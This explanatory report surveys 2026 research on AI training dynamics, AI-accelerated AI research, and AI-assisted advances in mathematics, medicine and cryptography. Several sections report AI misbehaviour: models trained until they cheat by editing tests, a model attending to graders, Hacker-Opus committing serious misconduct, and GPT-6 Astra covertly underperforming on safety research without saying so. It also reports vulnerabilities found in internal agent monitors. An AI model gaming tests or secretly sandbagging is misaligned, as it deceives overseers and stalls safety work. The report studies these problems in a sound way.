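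The researchers then tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training that rewards cheating can therefore make a model more sensitive to graders in general, though the size of the effect varies a lot.

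All the evidence about change during o3's training comes from one run of one model family. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and training repeatedly before they got reliable results. Because the method took this much work, a negative result on another company's model would be weak evidence that the model wasn't reward-seeking. Still, they cite signs of similar behaviour in an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of that model's internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

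### Why unrewarded behaviour spreads

Reinforcement learning makes whole answers more or less likely, along with everything those answers have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that an observer can see in an answer, such as flattery, the equation is

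change in the average trait level = covariance(ω, s)

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if training makes answers with the trait more likely. The equation needs a second term for traits inside the model, such as patterns of internal activity, because training can change how strongly the same answer shows them.

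Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes these answers 1.3 times as likely and all others 0.8 times as likely. Agreement then rises to 52 per cent. This 12-point rise equals the covariance, 0.12, between agreeing with the user and the factor by which an answer's likelihood changes. In the equation, agreement rises whenever it is more common in high-scoring answers, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

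Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person. The model earned a reward for choosing the correct answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. With four options, a random guess would be right only a quarter of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic would score better by trusting suggestions that are right at least half the time.

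Although the scoring in this experiment was perfectly accurate, the training taught the model to defer to people who were wrong. Better scoring alone can't prevent such side effects. The developer also needs to include training questions on which the unwanted habit leads to wrong answers, and to check for habits that the score doesn't measure. The equation also implies that selection can't amplify a trait that none of the model's answers show.

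In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework separately measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find out which to change. A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

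Suppose a developer trains a model equally on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind helps in 1 per cent of the training, but working out what the grader will check could help in all of it. This would be a problem for general-purpose models, which developers deliberately train on many kinds of task, while a model trained only to recommend shoes might learn just a few sales tricks.

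### Whether commercial uses are worse

Any use of AI with a score to maximise can teach a model to pursue the score, so commercial uses aren't uniquely dangerous. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that when a program checks only a model's final answer, training reinforces an answer reached by cheating as strongly as one reached by honest work. This applies to mathematics and coding as much as to sales. Anthropic's refusal to carry advertising removes one bad incentive, but not those that come from training models to pass coding tests.

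Uses still differ in how easily a model can get a high score without doing the job. A model may persuade a customer with a false claim about a product, and a coding agent may be able to edit the tests. Cheating is much harder when a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, although a model could still prove an easier statement than its user wanted. Commercial training also directly rewards influencing people, which makes manipulation a more likely side effect than in mathematics.

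Models that had learned to cheat on graded tasks committed more serious misconduct in these experiments than models that had learned to sell. The comparison isn't fair, because Hacker-Opus was far more capable than El and Zou's models and had the tools to attack computer systems. A model of the same size trained on sales might also do serious damage. But the results are evidence against the idea that an AI company could avoid misalignment by choosing respectable customers.

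### Large production models

The o3 versions in Højmark's study lacked the safety training that most commercial models go through. Safety training might make a model's behaviour depend less on graders, or it might only teach the model that graders reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of being graded. They think this could become a bigger problem as models improve, but they haven't measured it in released models.

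Hacker-Opus is also unusual because Anthropic chose training environments that it would normally try to repair or remove. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such environments remain in ordinary training. Qi and colleagues say that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning. Released models still cheat. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

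Everyday experience suggests that cheating in tests doesn't necessarily lead to sabotage in ordinary work. Astral Codex Ten describes the argument of Nostalgebraist, a writer who regularly uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable and has seen overconfidence and invented facts, but no elaborate attempts to deceive. Nostalgebraist suspects that quick habits, such as a style of writing, carry over from training to ordinary use, while complicated schemes to get a high score don't. But one person's experience can't rule out rare failures, and Hacker-Opus also looked normal in most ordinary tests.

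A better test of commercial training would take three copies of one large model and train one on sales, another on coding and the third on randomly chosen answers, using the same amount of compute for each. All three would then get the same safety training. If the sales copy became more deceptive than the others in unrelated work, that would be good evidence that commercial use carries a special danger. None of these studies made that comparison, and few organisations outside the largest AI companies could afford to.

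## Measurements of AI used to develop AI

AI companies now use their models to do a large share of the work of building the next ones. Much of this work consists of graded tasks, like those on which Hacker-Opus learned to cheat. It also creates a feedback loop, because a better model can speed up the development of its successor. Several organisations tried to measure this speedup in 2026. The most thorough attempt found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

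### The feedback loop and its bottlenecks

Building a model involves writing code, running experiments, working out why training failed and deciding what to try next. If AI does some of this faster, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up work on the one after it. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement when AI carries it out with little or no human help.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how the loop of AI improving AI could accelerate. Two years of progress might take one year, the next two years' worth six months, and the two years' worth after that three months. If the time kept halving, the total would never exceed two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months). This acceleration can't continue forever, so people disagree mainly about what will slow it and how soon.

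A formula from computer science, known as Amdahl's law, shows how the slowest work limits the rest:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the time the work took before AI that was spent on tasks AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those tasks become.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
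|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI does only a quarter of the work, making it faster hardly helps. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, two years of progress will take at least 2.4 months, however fast the AI is. The loop in which AI speeds up its own development can continue beyond that point only if AI takes over more of what people do.

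The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. In practice, researchers can change the mix, for example by testing many more ideas once code takes less time to write. Experiments are harder to speed up, because a week-long training run takes a week no matter who designed it. But an AI that chooses experiments well may need fewer of them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

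The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

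The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when other developers' models were included, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

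METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, and other causes added 0.2. By the formula above, AI would raise the pace to 1.8 if it made about half of the work ten times faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

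Faster AI progress doesn't by itself prove that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A single new training method developed by people can therefore change the trend.

The philosopher Toby Ord, as Rodriguez reports, explains Anthropic's scores differently. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the scores suggest an acceleration of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR didn't rely mainly on those scores, which were just the part of its evidence that it could publish.

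Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

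METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Claude. During their wider contacts, Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict therefore reviewed the member's work.

The true acceleration could be larger or smaller than METR's estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved less at other work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident of this.

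### Staff surveys and lines of code

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. The two figures are compatible, though, because if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up would be about 2.

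AI may also increase how much people produce by more than it increases the value of their work. Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

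Code counts are more objective but no easier to interpret. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, but if METR is right, the pace of progress only doubled.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used economic models to estimate how much more research this implied. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, all of the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

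One reader of Kwa's note objected that even instant coding would only double the number of projects researchers could finish, if they used to spend half their time coding and every project still needs the same amount of other work. They would then need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means they are using it differently, perhaps to test ideas they would once have rejected without a test. Many of those ideas may be worth little.

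### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. To make the estimate, Anthropic's models rated samples of work from internal records, such as Slack messages, on a six-level scale.

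Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led or worked closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the measured work and did none of it fully on its own. These figures fit METR's estimate under some assumptions. If Claude makes the 26 per cent it leads ten times faster, makes another 64 per cent 1.5 times faster and doesn't affect the other 10 per cent, the overall speed-up is 1.8. However, nobody outside Anthropic knows how much time Claude saves on each kind of task, and a model may overrate work by models like itself.

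Claude would have to do much more before each model could build the next without people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers reported early signs of such contributions. Deciding what to do next is one obstacle. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice beat the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. People are more likely to have chosen badly at difficult points, so the test probably overstates Claude's ability.

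*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model's attempts were 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

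This matters because a shortage of compute is one of the main reasons to expect the loop to slow down. If a company needs less than half as much compute for each result, it can do more than twice as much research with the same chips. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and someone else had already decided that those problems were worth solving.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior staff and looked at its code and test scores. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of its production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human work, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). Staff handed 11.9 per cent of changes over entirely to agents in September, up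 from 7.5 per cent in April.

Google DeepMind's finding is closer to METR's than it first seems. The company's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, about 30 per cent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could reflect either chance or a real acceleration. A 30 per cent acceleration would match the lowest figure that METR said wouldn't surprise it for Anthropic. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and investment.

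Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic in public. Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as the lab's chief, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have counted ordinary help from AI as recursive self-improvement. The October figures are better evidence than either remark because Google DeepMind explained how it got them.

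### How automated AI research raises the stakes

Faster development leaves less time to find faults. Suppose a company builds a new model every year and takes three months to test each one. If development speeds up fourfold, the next model will be ready just as testing of the previous one ends. The company must then test faster, test less or delay releasing models. If it delays, it would lose some of the lead it automated its research to gain.

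A missed fault could also affect later models. Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound under self-improvement, "growing more frequent but less understood", as quoted by The Decoder. For example, a model that cheats on tests might write the tests for its successor.

People already check only a small share of the work AI agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Automatic monitors check every action before an agent takes it, and they blocked roughly 21,000 out of a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This may be a sensible way to use scarce staff, but it makes safety depend heavily on the automatic monitors. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research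 found several vulnerabilities within three weeks when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems.

Outsiders may not know about the strongest models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and these models are an important part of the evidence that progress has accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that including new internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A government that studied only products on sale would underestimate how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

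Even a published risk report can mislead. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the company was to the limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

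A lead could also compound. Suppose two companies are level, and one doubles its pace a year before the other does. By the end of that year, it is ahead by what used to be a year's progress. Once the rival also doubles its pace, the gap stays the same size but takes the rival only six months to cover. But if the leader's pace keeps rising, the gap may keep growing. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence implies that other companies could copy some of its methods, which would make a lead harder to keep. The risk of being copied also gives every leading company a reason to keep its methods secret.

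### Hidden underperformance on safety research

Automating AI research would be less dangerous if AI sped up safety research as much as other AI research. OpenAI staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles during some safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research, and it did not say that it was doing worse work.

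Giving researchers poor work without a warning is more worrying than openly refusing, because they may conclude that a good safety method has failed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference between the two kinds of work, and the gap in Astra grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

Astra's drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring, so it probably wasn't trying to make AI more dangerous. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. But safety researchers often have to create dangerous behaviour to study it, and a model that secretly underperforms on such work could hold back their research even if its motives were good.

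### The case for automating AI research

AI research also includes safety research, and there are far too few people to do all of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small published models, including deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The agents succeeded on all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

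This is good evidence that AI can help with problems that people have identified and can measure, but weaker evidence that it can help with faults that nobody has noticed or that a capable model is hiding. Small models may also be easier to correct than the leading companies' models. Even so, automated researchers could solve many known problems and leave people more time for the difficult ones.

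How much this helps depends on how companies divide the work. In one week of July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was higher, about 12 per cent, for research driven by AI. A company with automated researchers could also stop using them to build more capable models for six months, and have all of them test and correct the model it already had.

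Faster AI research would also bring benefits in other fields sooner, including new medicines if Amodei is right about biology. Those benefits are a reason to speed up AI research only if the extra speed doesn't add too much risk. A company can often get some of the same benefits by giving more medical researchers access to its existing model.

### Rules on internal use

California's SB 53 is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal use. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments, but these are confidential. Developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others. The law sets no limit on how much risk a company may take or how fast it may automate its research.

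The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the market. Its introductory text excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Companies could argue about whether automated AI research fits that description. Kwon and Casper point to another weakness in such rules. Companies keep changing their internal systems, so an assessment made at one moment may soon be out of date.

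Company promises go further but are easier to change. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By that point, it planned to have security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers and to monitor all of its AI development. In a November 2026 filing, the company said it had reached the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic hasn't said what it will do as a result, only that it is evaluating the implications. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations permanent places inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

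In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments are voluntary.

Some members of Congress want binding rules. Ro Khanna has announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in about three years.

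## Case reports from science, computer security and war

Evidence about AI in advanced science, codebreaking and war comes mainly from individual cases. A well-documented case can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how common it is, because people rarely report failed attempts. If an AI system solves a famous problem, for example, its developer may have tried it on one problem or a thousand.

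### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, which had been assumed in many results in number theory and some in computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

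The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also checked the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other successful checks, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

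Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof contains no extra assumptions, which is far less work than reading the proof. Alpöge had a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument. He warns that his account of them "might make zero sense".

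The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. A month before the proof appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

The proof shows that a mathematician working with AI can solve a problem that no one else had solved in 167 years, but not what Claude could have done alone or with a less gifted partner. Alpöge had finished at the top of his class at Harvard and had wanted to prove the hypothesis since he was young. But the case isn't isolated, since OpenAI posted solutions to hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems in October.

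Success in mathematics is a poor guide to how fast AI will advance other sciences. A computer could check this proof within a day, which fits the argument that AI improves first at work that is easy to check. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Sutherland expects mathematicians to spend years working out how to apply the proof.

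### Drugs designed with AI

Longer lives can justify much more danger than extra wealth can, so medicine matters more in deciding how much risk to accept. One of the best-documented AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

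In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 who took the placebo. The result is promising, but the groups were small and their margins of error overlapped. The trial mainly tested safety, so only a larger and longer one could show whether the drug keeps people alive.

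Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to picking the molecule in early 2021. The trial results appeared more than four years later. Even if AI had done the first stage in a day, the results would have come only about a year and a half sooner. Most of the time went on laboratory tests, recruiting patients, treating them and analysing the results.

Other drugs have had mixed results. The company Recursion used AI to identify REC-994 as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, but dropped it in May 2025 because an apparent benefit in an early trial hadn't lasted. In December 2025, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. Its designers had used physics simulations along with machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed.

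These cases show that AI can help produce drugs that work in people. They don't show whether such drugs succeed more often than others, partly because companies decide which of their drugs to advertise as products of AI. The success rate could matter more than the speed of design. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, so if AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Amodei's hope of much faster progress in biology probably depends on such improvements, because AI can't make it possible to test a 12-week treatment in less than 12 weeks.

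### Published weaknesses in new encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Widely used systems such as RSA rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but a powerful enough quantum computer could. Governments and companies have therefore begun to replace these systems with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. The American standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

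By the summer of 2026, AI had helped to rule out HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST had been considering for a further standard. (Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it.) Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release, helped to find a weakness in the scheme. CyberScoop reported that the weakness halved HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would have to double in size to give the same protection.

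Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its finding in June and published it on 28 July, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the next day. Experts had been free to attack the scheme since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of review. Because HAWK wasn't yet a standard, the discovery prevented a possible mistake without exposing systems in use.

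In the same research, Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of another encryption system. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that the method was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. AI can therefore produce findings faster than they can be checked, unless a computer can do the checking.

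The November results concerned lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices with extra structure that makes encryption more efficient. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum method that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than existing attacks, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

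A method can be faster in theory and useless in practice. Suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps to break a key of size n, and the new one takes n¹⁰⁰ steps. For a key of size 100, the old method needs about 10³⁰ steps and the new one 10²⁰⁰. For a key of size 10,000, the old method needs about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps and the new one only 10⁴⁰⁰. The new method is faster for the larger key, but no computer could finish either calculation. Researchers who reviewed the real attack told NPR that it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

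Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in lattices without the extra structure. In iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, called the finding "a big theoretical result" but said it would take many more surprising breakthroughs to make it a real threat. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, expects the attack to improve soon. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources.

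Anthropic had privately shared the findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Rumours then spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) recounts that *Nature* published a story on 26 November about a possibly devastating breakthrough, and that a cryptic post about the review group's website added to the speculation. Hours before Anthropic published, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

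Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners that the results didn't affect them. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me", as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). His complaint is fair, because secrecy protects people when an attacker could use a finding at once, and nobody could have built the machine this attack needs. The two weeks of private review gave outside experts time to check the work, but Anthropic could have announced during that time that current systems were safe while keeping the details private.

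### Withheld weaknesses in encryption now in use

A separate and more urgent discovery became public two days after the lattice papers. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and spies on foreign communications, urged agencies with national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But in a joint statement, the NSA and two other American agencies said that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems.

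On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the affected systems or publish their methods.

| | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
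|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind two new standards, at key sizes nobody uses | Some systems that protect the internet now |
| What is public | Full papers and proofs | That the weaknesses exist, but no details |
| Who can check them | Any cryptographer | Governments and others with access to the findings |

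Britain's cyber security agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the discovery doesn't break RSA-2048, a version of RSA used in online finance. Unlike with the lattice results, outsiders still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

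When AI finds a weakness in encryption, the discovery can make encryption both more and less secure. It gives defenders a reason to replace the vulnerable systems, but anyone who steals the method could attack those that remain. The weaknesses already existed, so a spy agency or criminal group might have found them before AI did. Defenders therefore benefit most if they learn of a weakness first and can act on it quickly. They could drop HAWK in a day, but replacing encryption throughout the internet will take years.

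Cryptographers come to trust a system when many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist and member of the review group, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try. Failed attacks are useful evidence too, but AI companies have less reason to publicise them than successful ones. Chris Peikert, another member, wants the companies to publish their failures and give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models.

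New encryption can't protect data that someone has already copied. Suppose a spy copies a hospital's encrypted records in 2027, and the hospital switches to new encryption in 2028. If the records remain sensitive for 20 years, anyone who learns to break the old encryption before 2047 can still do harm with them. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

### What telling governments first achieved

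The companies told the American government first, so the NSA could issue its advice to defenders before the companies announced their findings and before attackers had any details. Nine companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice on the day it came out. The next day, NIST said it would retire older encryption standards earlier than planned, but gave no new dates.

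The official deadlines still leave a long period of exposure. A White House memo from June gives American agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, and until 2035 to move the remaining systems. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work and advised most users to take "a measured approach". OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. The two companies may be moving faster because they know more about the weaknesses, but they also have fewer old systems than a government.

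Telling governments first didn't settle whether the research should continue. The NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* recounts that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had reportedly told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, warning that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". But the joint statement argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and AFP took the statement as a sign that the testing was continuing.

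The companies' argument is stronger because both found weaknesses independently. If two teams could do it within months of each other, a third may soon do the same. But OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best models in the world. If their likely adversaries are a year behind, a pause could give defenders a year to replace vulnerable systems before anyone else finds the weaknesses, and there would be fewer secrets to steal in the meantime. Nobody outside the companies and governments has enough information to compare these risks properly.

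Governments may also want to exploit the weaknesses they learn about, since an agency that intercepts foreign communications could gain a lot from one that other countries haven't repaired. The NSA's public advice helped defenders in this case, but the public can't tell whether the agency also uses the findings for spying. An independent panel that received the details at the same time could at least check that officials weren't holding back warnings for their own advantage.

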